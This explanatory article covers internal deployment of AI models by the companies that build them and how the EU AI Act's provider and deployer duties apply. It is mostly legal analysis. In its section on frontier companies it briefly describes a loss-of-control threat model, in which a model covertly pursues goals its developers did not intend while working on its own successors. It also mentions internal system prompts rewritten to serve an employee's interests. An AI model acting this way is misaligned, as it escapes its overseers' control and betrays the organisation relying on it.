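# AI accountability when the developer, deployer and user are the same organisation

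## Developers, deployers and users, and the company that is all three

AI accountability means the rules and practices that make people and organisations answer for what an AI system does. It includes duties to test a system before use, document it, report the harm it causes and compensate the people it injures. Most AI laws attach these duties to roles, placing some on the company that builds a system and others on the organisation that uses it. The duties are divided as if these were always separate parties linked by a sale or licence, but sometimes they are the same organisation. A bank may write and use its own credit-scoring software, and the companies that train the most capable AI models use them internally, often before anyone outside has seen them.

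### The roles

For example, a software firm builds a hiring tool that ranks job applications and sells it under its own name. An employer buys the tool and runs it on every application for its warehouse jobs. One of the employer's recruiters opens the ranking each morning and decides whom to call.

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the software firm is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. American laws mostly use the word "developer". The employer is the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The recruiter, who gives the system its inputs and acts on its outputs, is the *user* in the everyday sense, but the Act has no separate role for recruiters. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had "user" where the final text has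 "deployer", so a commentary from 2021 on the duties of users is about the employer.

These roles depend on what an organisation does, so one organisation can hold all of them. If the employer had told its own engineers to write the ranking program, it would be both provider and deployer, and the recruiter would be one of its employees. An organisation that is developer, deployer and user of the same system is a *single actor*.

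### Internal deployment

For AI companies, the usual name for this situation is internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment can be a stage before release or last for the system's whole life. Meta, for instance, kept TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, for work on its own platforms, Instagram and Facebook.

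Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development. They argue that an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and generating value, which excludes tools that engineers are still building. In an AI company the two can overlap, because staff may do their daily work with a model that is still being trained. Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use late in the model's training, and a growing number of staff used them. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites the model's system card for this, the technical document a developer publishes with a model, and finds similar signs of early in-house use for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

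Pistillo also cautions that "internal deployment", as companies and researchers use the phrase, is broader than the AI Act's definition of a deployer. A company can deploy a model internally in this broader sense even if it is unsettled whether the Act's duties for deployers or providers apply.

### What the models do in-house

Stix and colleagues sort internal uses by how much work people hand over to the model. When they hand over little, an employee asks the model questions or has it speed up a task. When they hand over more, the model takes over part of someone's work, and a person or another AI system acts on the result. When they hand over the most, the model functions as a virtual worker that runs a project and makes decisions.

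Writing software is the best-documented use. Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the share had reached 75% by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers still approved the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The two companies may count differently, so the percentages are better evidence of growth than of which company uses AI more.

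In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of AI writing 90% of code within the company, and Kwon and Casper repeat the figure as company-wide. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes the exchange in full. When asked whether the claim covered all code, Amodei said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". The 2026 figure of over 80% is safer to rely on.

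Anthropic uses Claude to diagnose faults and review code as well as to write it. When a routine upgrade at the company began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little instruction. Claude isolated the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that the company estimates would normally take two to three days. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged, so the same family of models writes most of the code and helps check it.

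Research has begun to move the same way. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

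Such agents also hand work to one another, so a user of an internal model may be another AI system. Stix and colleagues allow for cases where AI systems are the only users. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). By Anthropic's own measure, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development work that month, up from 1% in March. The company added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

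Companies also use AI internally for work other than building AI. Pistillo mentions human resources and legal departments. Kwon and Casper point to companies that use internal models to analyse their customers' behaviour or moderate content, and cite Elon Musk's statement that the model Grok would read every post and watch every video on his platform, more than 100 million a day. Such systems affect the public even though only the company uses them.

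### How internal use differs from release

Developers normally restrain a model before releasing it to the public. They train it to refuse harmful requests, add filters and may also switch off some abilities, such as running code or browsing the internet. Some of these restraints may be missing inside the company. Researchers at frontier companies work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research. The public never receives these versions, so the company can keep using them internally long after another version of the same model goes on sale. Stix and colleagues argue that safeguards often reduce capability and that a company gains less in reputation from refining a tool only its staff will see, which is another reason to expect the difference to persist.

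Permissions also differ: outside customers use a defined interface that the company meters and logs, while an internal system may be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and call other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues observe that such an employee could tell the system to serve the employee's own interests. Staff at some companies may also train private variants of a model, which colleagues then reuse without checking.

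Public evidence of how far this describes any actual company is limited. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues called their account of safeguards speculative and found no public evidence of what permissions internal systems held. Anthropic's later publications fill in part of the picture for one firm. The cluster episode shows that permissions there are wide, but the company also reports that it screens every action its agents take on the main internal platform before the action goes ahead. It says it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August 2026. A model that refuses less often does not necessarily have fewer controls around it. However, both figures come from Anthropic, and a customer had no way to check them against experience.

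That absence of customers may matter more than any technical setting. Once a model is on the market, buyers complain, journalists write about it, academics probe it and competitors look for its faults, whatever the developer discloses. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates no such signals, so regulators cannot work out on their own which systems exist or what they do. Customers also want a product that stays the same from week to week, which pushes a developer towards numbered versions and release dates, while staff can work with a system that changes continuously. Outsiders can still examine internal systems, but only at the company's invitation, as with the risk assessment exercises that METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists for 2026.

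### The gap before release

In the best-known case, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. The company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024, and it kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* treats months of internal use as the norm for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

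Stix and colleagues and Redwood Research disagree about whether the interval before release is growing or shrinking, though both reason from competition. Stix and colleagues expected companies to hold their best systems back for longer, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its owner in the laboratory than on the market, and keeping it private prevents rivals from using it or knowing it exists. They cite Safe Superintelligence, which plans to have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would presumably keep every system it builds before then to itself. Redwood Research says competitive pressure now leads companies to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation, so employees learn about new capabilities not much earlier than everyone else.

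So far, the newer evidence supports Redwood Research on the length of the gap. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say the gap is generally "weeks or months". They report that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in 2026, well short of GPT-4's six months. Yet elapsed time is a poor measure of how much a company does with a model before outsiders know of it. When GPT-4 was awaiting release, an AI model could at most help an engineer with snippets of code. Thousands of agents working on a company's own systems for six weeks can do far more than a model used that way for six months, with more chances for something to go wrong.

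### Banks, public authorities and frontier companies

Single actors existed long before frontier AI. Examples include a bank that scores loan applicants with its own model and a tax authority that builds a tool to select returns for audit. Stix and colleagues use a definition that covers such organisations in principle, since it applies to any AI system, but they set small, specialised systems aside because limited capabilities and narrow use make severe harm unlikely in most cases.

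That judgement is only about catastrophe and does not rule out other harms. A faulty credit model can lead a bank to wrongly refuse credit to thousands of people, but those people know that the bank has refused them and have a decision to contest. When a frontier company uses a model to help train the next one, nobody outside the company receives a decision.

The frontier company has also drawn most of the attention for other reasons. Its models are general, so a list of approved purposes covers little of what they could do. Kwon and Casper stress that what a company does with its models internally shapes which models the public gets later, and how soon. Stix and colleagues are also concerned with far graver harms than a wrongly refused loan. One is loss of control, in which a model that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend works on its own successors. The other is a build-up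 of power in one company that nobody outside detects in time. Both scenarios are forecasts about systems more capable than those of 2025, but they rest on AI doing a growing share of AI research, and published figures now document that practice.

When one company builds a model, runs it and is its only user, which of the duties that lawmakers wrote for separate parties still apply to it? Who outside the company could tell whether it had met them?

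## What the split between provider and deployer does, and what is lost without it

The EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer in most detail for high-risk systems. These include AI systems in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. The hiring tool from the warehouse example is high-risk because it filters job applications and evaluates candidates. Writing software and doing AI research are not on the list, so this part of the Act does not cover most of what a frontier company does with its own models, but it does apply if the company's personnel department uses its model to rank applicants.

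### How the duties fit together

Before any sale, the software firm must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, as Article 14 requires. The recruiter must be able to understand what the ranking can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, resist the habit of accepting the top-ranked candidates, overrule it and stop it. The firm can build some safeguards into the software, such as a stop button. It must also identify in advance the safeguards that only the employer can carry out, such as having someone read a sample of the rejected applications.

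Article 13 requires the system to come with instructions for use. These cover its intended purpose, the accuracy the firm measured in testing, any foreseeable circumstances in which it could threaten safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

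Article 16 lists the provider's duties. One is to have a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and record-keeping, and a framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. Before the sale, the provider must also carry out a *conformity assessment* to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that recruitment tools still follow the *internal control* route, in which no outside body takes part. The provider verifies its own quality system, examines its own technical documentation and checks that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, assuming responsibility for compliance. Finally, it adds the CE mark,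 which indicates that a product meets EU rules, and registers the tool in a public EU database.

The employer then has its own duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Articles 26 and 27 from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Under Article 26, the employer must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may have the right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

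Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the tool and, where relevant, pass what it learns to the provider. If the employer suspects that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform both the provider (or its distributor) and the market surveillance authority, which enforces these rules. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.

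Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and what they will do if it happens, and then send the results to the authority. A city council must therefore do this assessment for a hiring tool, though a private warehouse operator with the same tool need not. A bank that scores customers with its own credit model must also do one.

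Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, some of it from deployers, and to use the data to judge whether the tool still complies. If it does not, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform deployers. A fault that the warehouse operator notices can therefore lead to a correction for a hospital that uses the same tool.

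### When the duties apply

Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation at national level.

The postponement covers the articles on instructions, human oversight, quality systems, deployers and impact assessments. It does not cover Article 43 on conformity assessment or Article 72 on monitoring after sale, which are in other parts of the Act and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. These two articles have little practical effect before December 2027, because the postponement also covers the rules for classifying a tool as high-risk and the requirements a provider would assess it against. The Act originally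 required a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts a high-risk system already in service on the starting date from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that finishes an in-house ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. The employer's own engineers would be the first to judge whether a change is significant, and would often be the only people who know about the change.

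### What a second organisation adds

When one organisation sells a tool to another, the buyer has to rely on instructions it did not write. The buyer is entitled only to those instructions, as the full technical documentation is for regulators. But the instructions contain the claims that matter most in use, and a false statement about accuracy is riskier to make to a customer who will act on it than in a file that outsiders may never see.

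The buyer then tests those claims under conditions the vendor did not choose. Suppose the vendor measured accuracy on office jobs in large cities. The warehouse operator receives applications from people with shorter CVs, more gaps between jobs and less fluent English, and within months its recruiters know whether the people the tool ranked highest do the job well. If the vendor was careless and did not test the tool on such applicants, it may learn of any problem only from the customer.

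A buyer can also decline to buy, or stop paying. The Act requires public authorities to refuse in one situation. If an authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is missing from the EU database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. A tool from outside the EU may also pass through an importer and a distributor. The importer must verify that the provider carried out the conformity assessment and drew up the documentation, and the distributor must check for the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions. Either must hold the product back if it has reason to think the product does not comply.

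Finally, a dissatisfied buyer can complain to the authority under Article 85, which gives that right to any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement. An employer that bought the system has more evidence than a rejected applicant, because it has seen thousands of decisions rather than one and holds at least some of the logs.

It is unclear how much of this buyers will do in practice. The duties have not started, so there is no enforcement record, and a small employer may lack both the staff to test a ranking tool and the bargaining power to demand answers from a large vendor. The arrangement can still help even if few buyers are diligent, because when a vendor sells the same tool to several hundred employers, one competent customer may expose a fault that affects all of them.

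### The same tool, built in-house

Suppose instead that the warehouse operator's own engineers write the ranking program, making the operator both provider and deployer. The provider's duties apply even though nothing is sold, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Holding both roles does not exempt the operator from any article. The table shows each duty in both versions of the example, and the last column shows who is left to receive it.

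| Duty | Tool bought from a vendor | Tool built in-house | Who receives it in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | The vendor writes them for a buyer | The employer writes them for its own recruiters | The employer itself |
| Design for human oversight (Art. 14) | The vendor specifies what the buyer must do | Engineers specify what colleagues must do | The employer itself |
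| Quality system and conformity assessment (Arts 17, 43) | The vendor checks its own work | The employer checks its own work | The authority, if it asks for the file |
| Registration (Art. 49) | The vendor registers the tool | The employer registers the tool | The public, as before |
| Use according to the instructions (Art. 26) | The employer keeps to limits the vendor set | The employer keeps to limits it can rewrite | The employer itself |
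| Warning of a risk (Art. 26) | The employer warns the vendor and the authority | The employer warns the authority | The authority only |
| Feedback from use (Arts 26, 72) | The employer informs the vendor | Recruiters inform engineers | The employer itself |
| Notice of corrections (Art. 20) | The vendor informs every deployer | Engineers inform recruiters | The employer itself |
| Impact assessment, where owed (Art. 27) | The deployer draws on the vendor's information and notifies the authority | The deployer draws on its own information and notifies the authority | The authority, as before |
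| Notice and explanation to applicants (Arts 26, 86) | The employer informs them | The employer informs them | The applicants, as before |

The employer's duties to itself remain legally binding. If it writes no instructions for its in-house tool, it breaks Article 13 just as a vendor would, and an authority that finds out can act. But an outside customer would notice missing instructions on the first day, whereas if the employer's engineers explain the tool to its recruiters in conversation, nobody outside the company learns that the document is missing.

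The in-house version also weakens the idea of an intended purpose. A vendor sets its product's purpose in the instructions and sales material, and a customer that modifies the tool for a new purpose can become the provider itself and take on all the provider's duties. The warehouse operator wrote the purpose of its own tool and can rewrite it. If the company adapts a program for ranking warehouse applicants so that it also selects staff for redundancy, the Act will normally treat this as a *substantial modification*, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose, and will require a new conformity assessment. Article 43 requires one even if the same deployer continues to use the system, so the lawmakers anticipated such cases. But the people who want the change also decide whether it is substantial, and then carry out the new assessment.

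In-house development also removes a check on classification. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk despite a use listed in Annex III, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, but there is no buyer who might ask why a product that sorts job applications has no CE mark. The Act limits this problem by treating any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk, which makes it hard to exempt a tool that scores candidates on their personal characteristics.

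In practice employers often fall between the two versions. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Freshfields, most employers will probably be deployers, but they can easily become providers. For example, a company might give a general-purpose chatbot its internal policies so that staff can ask it questions. The company could count as the provider if it puts the assistant into service under its own name, but it probably remains a deployer if it keeps the vendor's branding and only adds its own data. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool may also become a provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

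A second company stays involved in these mixed cases. When a deployer becomes the provider of someone else's system, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt only if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A company that builds its own high-risk tool on another firm's model needs a written agreement with that supplier about information and technical access. A frontier company that ranks its applicants with its own model has no outside vendor or model supplier.

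The amended Act expressly covers that company's situation. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions that include many financial systems. Its authority extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. A single regulator can therefore examine the frontier company's model, its hiring tool and how its recruiters use that tool. This improves supervision, although the AI Office would still have to find a reason to investigate.

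### The self-review threat

The weakness in the in-house arrangement is what auditors call a *self-review threat*, the risk that someone will not properly evaluate earlier work that they or their firm did and that they now rely on. The international code of ethics for accountants lists it among the dangers to an auditor's judgement. The standard example is an accounting firm that prepares a client's accounts and then audits them.

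The code treats self-review separately from self-interest because a reviewer can fail without wanting to hide anything. Suppose the warehouse operator's engineers train their tool on ten years of hiring decisions and measure success by how often its ranking agrees with what recruiters decided. They show the result to the personnel department, whose members made those decisions and so see agreement as a good sign. If recruiters used to pass over people who had taken time off to care for children, the tool will do the same, and the test will count each such rejection as correct, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

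An outside vendor could make the same mistake with its own data, but not all of its customers would have made the decisions it used to train the tool. Some of them would see people they would have hired being rejected. The disagreement would not prove who was right, but it would give someone a reason to investigate.

Separating provider from deployer reduces the self-review threat, because the buyer has different assumptions and interests from the vendor, but does not remove it. The vendor still reviews its own product before the sale, and the manager who chose the product has a purchase to defend. The buyer also differs from an auditor in that it wants the tool to work and may prefer not to hear that it does not. Audit firms deal with the threat by giving the review to people who did not do the work or, where that is not enough, by turning the work down. A single actor can set up a separate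 review team, but it cannot easily turn the work down because it has no outside client to refuse.

### The problem of many hands

There is also a serious case for the single actor. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when companies were already assembling software from parts written by many different teams.

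The bought version of the hiring tool has this problem. Suppose it rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones. The vendor blames the employer for using unrepresentative data, and the employer says it followed the vendor's instructions. Both blame the supplier of the underlying model, which says it never recommended the model for hiring. Each may be partly right. The Act leaves room for the dispute because it makes the employer responsible for input data only to the extent that the employer controls that data, and requires the vendor and the employer to keep only the logs under their own control.

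A company that built the tool itself can use none of these defences. It chose the training data, wrote the instructions, supplied the job applications and made the decisions, so every relevant article applies to the same legal person. It can also investigate faster, because it holds all the logs, needs no contract to obtain technical information and can correct a fault on the day it finds one. Its design work should be easier too. A provider must take into account the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers, which a vendor has to guess but in-house engineers can learn by watching the recruiters at work. The rejected applicant may also benefit, since an employer can better explain a program it wrote than one it licensed.

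These are large advantages, and for a company that wants to find its own mistakes they may outweigh the loss of an outside reader. But they do less to solve Thompson's problem than they first appear to. Thompson was writing about officials within government, and merging vendor and employer leaves just as many people involved. The law can fine the company without deciding which of them was at fault, but the company still has to know whether the data team, the product manager or the head of recruitment should have acted. The responsibility framework in Article 17 is meant to settle this, and here a single actor starts with no advantage over a vendor.

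The advantage of having only one organisation to blame also depends on somebody discovering the harm. Two companies in a dispute have strong reason to produce evidence against each other, which a regulator or court can use. When one organisation fills both roles, there is no second company to contradict its account. In the hiring example, rejected applicants may provide some of the missing scrutiny, because the employer must tell them that it used the tool. That scrutiny is absent when an internal system makes no decisions about outsiders.

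### How much the merger changes at the assessment stage

Assessment is almost identical for a bought hiring tool and one built in-house, because the Act provides for no independent inspector in either case. Providers of systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration, assess these themselves through internal control. The exception is biometrics, such as remote facial recognition, where a *notified body* (an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products) may have to take part. A provider of a biometric system can still choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Regulated products follow the procedures of their own sector, which often require an outside body.

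An employer that builds its own recruitment tool loses no independent check before first use, because a vendor's tool would not have had one either. The employer and the vendor must each produce the same paperwork for the authorities, keep it for ten years and hand it over on a reasoned request. The authorities can demand access to either one's training and testing data, and can examine the source code if doing so is necessary and other means have failed.

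Self-assessment makes the buyer more important, though, because the buyer is the first outsider the Act brings into contact with the system. If a notified body had already tested a hiring tool, the buyer's experience would be a second safeguard. Under internal control, it is the only routine safeguard until a regulator takes an interest. When the employer also builds the tool, it can go from design to daily use without involving a notified body or an outside buyer.

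The Commission could change this without a new law. Article 43 lets it require outside assessment for the other seven areas of Annex III, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. The rule would apply to in-house builders as well as vendors, since both must complete the assessment before they put a system into service. The notified body would then be the first outsider to read an in-house tool's documents.

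## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model used only inside the company that built it

The AI Act covers an employer that builds its own hiring tool because the employer puts the tool into service for its own use. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a frontier company that gives an unreleased model to its own staff. The Act has no specific rule on internal deployment. It sets one test for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, and a company that sells nothing is less likely to meet the test for models.

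Here, a model is the trained network, and a system is something that a person or another program can operate, usually a model with an interface, tools and permissions. Engineers using an in-house coding agent therefore use both, but the Act may cover the system without covering the model inside it.

Most of the duties at stake come from the Act's rules on models. Coding and AI research are not high-risk uses, so a company has few duties for its coding agent even if the agent counts as a covered system. But under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these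 duties since 2 August 2026.

### Systems that a company uses itself

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to any provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, wherever the provider is headquartered. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo argues that a company that opens a system to its own staff supplies it. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product rules equate it with making something available, and a provider can put a system into service free of charge. Pistillo adds that the intended purpose, which the provider sets, can be internal, and that the definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users work for the provider.

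The words "for own use" are the strongest argument for coverage, because they would be pointless if the Act covered only systems supplied to others. The words "in the Union" are a bigger obstacle. A Californian company that gives an agent to its Dublin office uses the agent in the Union. If all the users and servers are in California, the company has an obvious defence, although Pistillo considers the phrase's meaning unsettled.

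Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union", wherever the developer trained the system. A company that uses its own product under its own authority can be a deployer. Pistillo suggests that a foreign provider's technical staff in the EU could themselves be deployers. The company or its European subsidiary is a more natural candidate, since employees normally use a system under their employer's authority.

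Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output. Pistillo describes a company that runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe to use in their work. On this reading, the Act covers the system even though nobody in Europe uses it directly.

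Taken literally, the test of whether an AI system's output is used in the Union has almost no limit. In a briefing for providers, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that a company may be unable to control where an output goes once it leaves the platform, and that the boundary between intended and incidental European use is uncertain. Recital 22 partly limits the test by referring to output that the provider or deployer intends for use in the Union. A research memo that the company sends to a team in Paris meets that condition. It is less clear whether the condition covers a few lines of code that an internal agent wrote in San Francisco and that later run in an app on a phone in Paris.

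### Models and the meaning of "market"

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers of general-purpose models only for "placing on the market" those models. It mentions putting into service only for systems, and points (b) and (c) do not mention models. On a literal reading, a company can give a general-purpose model to its whole staff without owing any of the model duties. Recital 97 supports this reading because it says the duties apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

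One way to avoid the literal reading is to interpret "market" very broadly. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a system or model available on the Union market when it supplies it there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general manual on EU product rules, takes commercial activity to mean a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation extends the term to goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the same meaning applied to AI, a company would place a model on the market by giving it to its own engineers to use.

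Pistillo sets out this interpretation but doubts it. It strains the ordinary meaning of the words and removes nearly all the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The drafters also wrote "in the Union" in one definition and "on the Union market" in the other, which suggests they meant different things.

The better argument relies on another part of Recital 97. It concerns a provider that "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and then either markets the system or puts it into service. In that case, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market". The reasoning runs as follows:

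1. The company builds its model into a system, such as an agent with access to the codebase.
2. It gives the system to staff in the Union, and so puts it into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the company has then placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for models apply in addition to any duties for the system.

Pistillo finds this more persuasive because a frontier model is of little use to a company until someone builds it into a system. To automate research, for example, a model needs computing power, the company's code and permission to act. Google used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of AI models, including the ones inside AlphaEvolve. A model not built into a working system would stay outside the Act until release, but few valuable internal uses involve such a model.

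However, Recital 97 also contains an exclusion. The model duties "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The phrase "in any case" suggests that the exclusion overrides the rule on integration, so a company that has gone through all four steps can still be exempt from the model duties if its use meets these conditions.

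The Act does not define "essential". A company could argue that a process is essential only if the product could not exist without it, and that its coding agent is not essential because its engineers could write the same code by hand. A regulator could answer that a process is essential if the company depends on it to make what it sells. On that view, a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, would have difficulty arguing that its coding agent is not essential. The condition on rights is easier to apply. A model that ranks job applicants or moderates customers' posts affects people's rights even if only the company's staff use it. The exclusion fits routine tasks, such as searching the staff handbook or summarising meetings about office space.

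The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give examples, listed by Freshfields, of how a provider places a model on the market. Most involve customers, such as access through a programming interface, a cloud service, a public repository or a chatbot on a website, but the last is use for internal processes. This is the clearest official sign that a model can be on the market without any customers. The example cannot cover every internal use, because that would contradict the exclusion in Recital 97. It is consistent with the recital if it covers only internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights. The guidelines show how the Commission is likely to enforce the Act, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

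The legal weight of a recital is also limited. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice said that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. This weakens both parts of Recital 97, but it weakens the case for coverage more. Without the recital, the question depends on the words "placing on the market", and in ordinary language a company does not place a model on the market by using it only internally.

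Supporters of coverage can still appeal to the Act's purpose. Pistillo argues that it would be odd for the Act to cover an in-house system built on a narrow, less capable model while excluding the general-purpose models that could do the most harm and the systems that contain them. This argument is strongest if the exclusion applies to both the models and the systems. If it removes only the duties on models, the result is less odd, because lawmakers deliberately made the rules for models lighter than those for high-risk systems.

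### The exceptions for research and testing

Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company that never intends to sell its research model could argue that the model is permanently at that stage. Recital 97 limits the exclusion more narrowly, to models whose "sole purpose" before marketing is research, development and prototyping. On that version, a model that both runs experiments and writes product code does not qualify. If building a model into an in-house system also counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ends when staff start using that system. Article 3(63) therefore cannot settle whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, because the exclusion's effect depends on the answer.

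Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption is for the work of making a model, not for research that a finished model carries out. Making a model includes planning, the initial large training run and later fine-tuning, though Pistillo thinks it uncertain whether all of these stages qualify. Under Recital 25, the Act applies once a company puts the resulting system into service, so a company cannot rely on Article 2(8) for a system its staff already use for their work.

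It is hard to say when testing ends and use begins. Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 before its training had finished, and that use could count as late development or as early service. The company itself would be the first to judge which. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition does not easily fit a model that leaves a test environment by itself.

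Article 2(6) is different because it can apply to a finished model for as long as the company uses it. It exempts AI systems and models, and what they produce, when they are "specifically developed and put into service" for scientific research and development alone. The company must build the model for scientific research and development and use it for nothing else. A frontier company's main internal model, which also writes product code and helps the legal department, meets neither condition. Under Recital 25, any other AI system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act.

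The word "or" in "AI systems or AI models" leaves a possible loophole. A company might take its general-purpose model and build a system around it that can only run scientific experiments. It would have developed the system specifically for science, though not the model. Pistillo notes that the wording could exempt such a case, and that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. If the exemption applied, a company could take a particular deployment of a very capable model outside the Act by restricting the software around it.

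It is also unclear whether research on how to build better AI counts as "scientific", because the Act does not define the word. Recital 25 refers separately to "product-oriented research", which the Act covers once the company puts the resulting system into service. The drafters evidently saw a difference between the two kinds of research, but they did not explain how to tell them apart.

### An analogy with chemicals law

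To distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also separates the two and treats scientific research more leniently. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance describes such research as laboratory-scale work, with measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Product-oriented research means scientific development related to a product or the further development of a substance. The agency's examples include improving a production process in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

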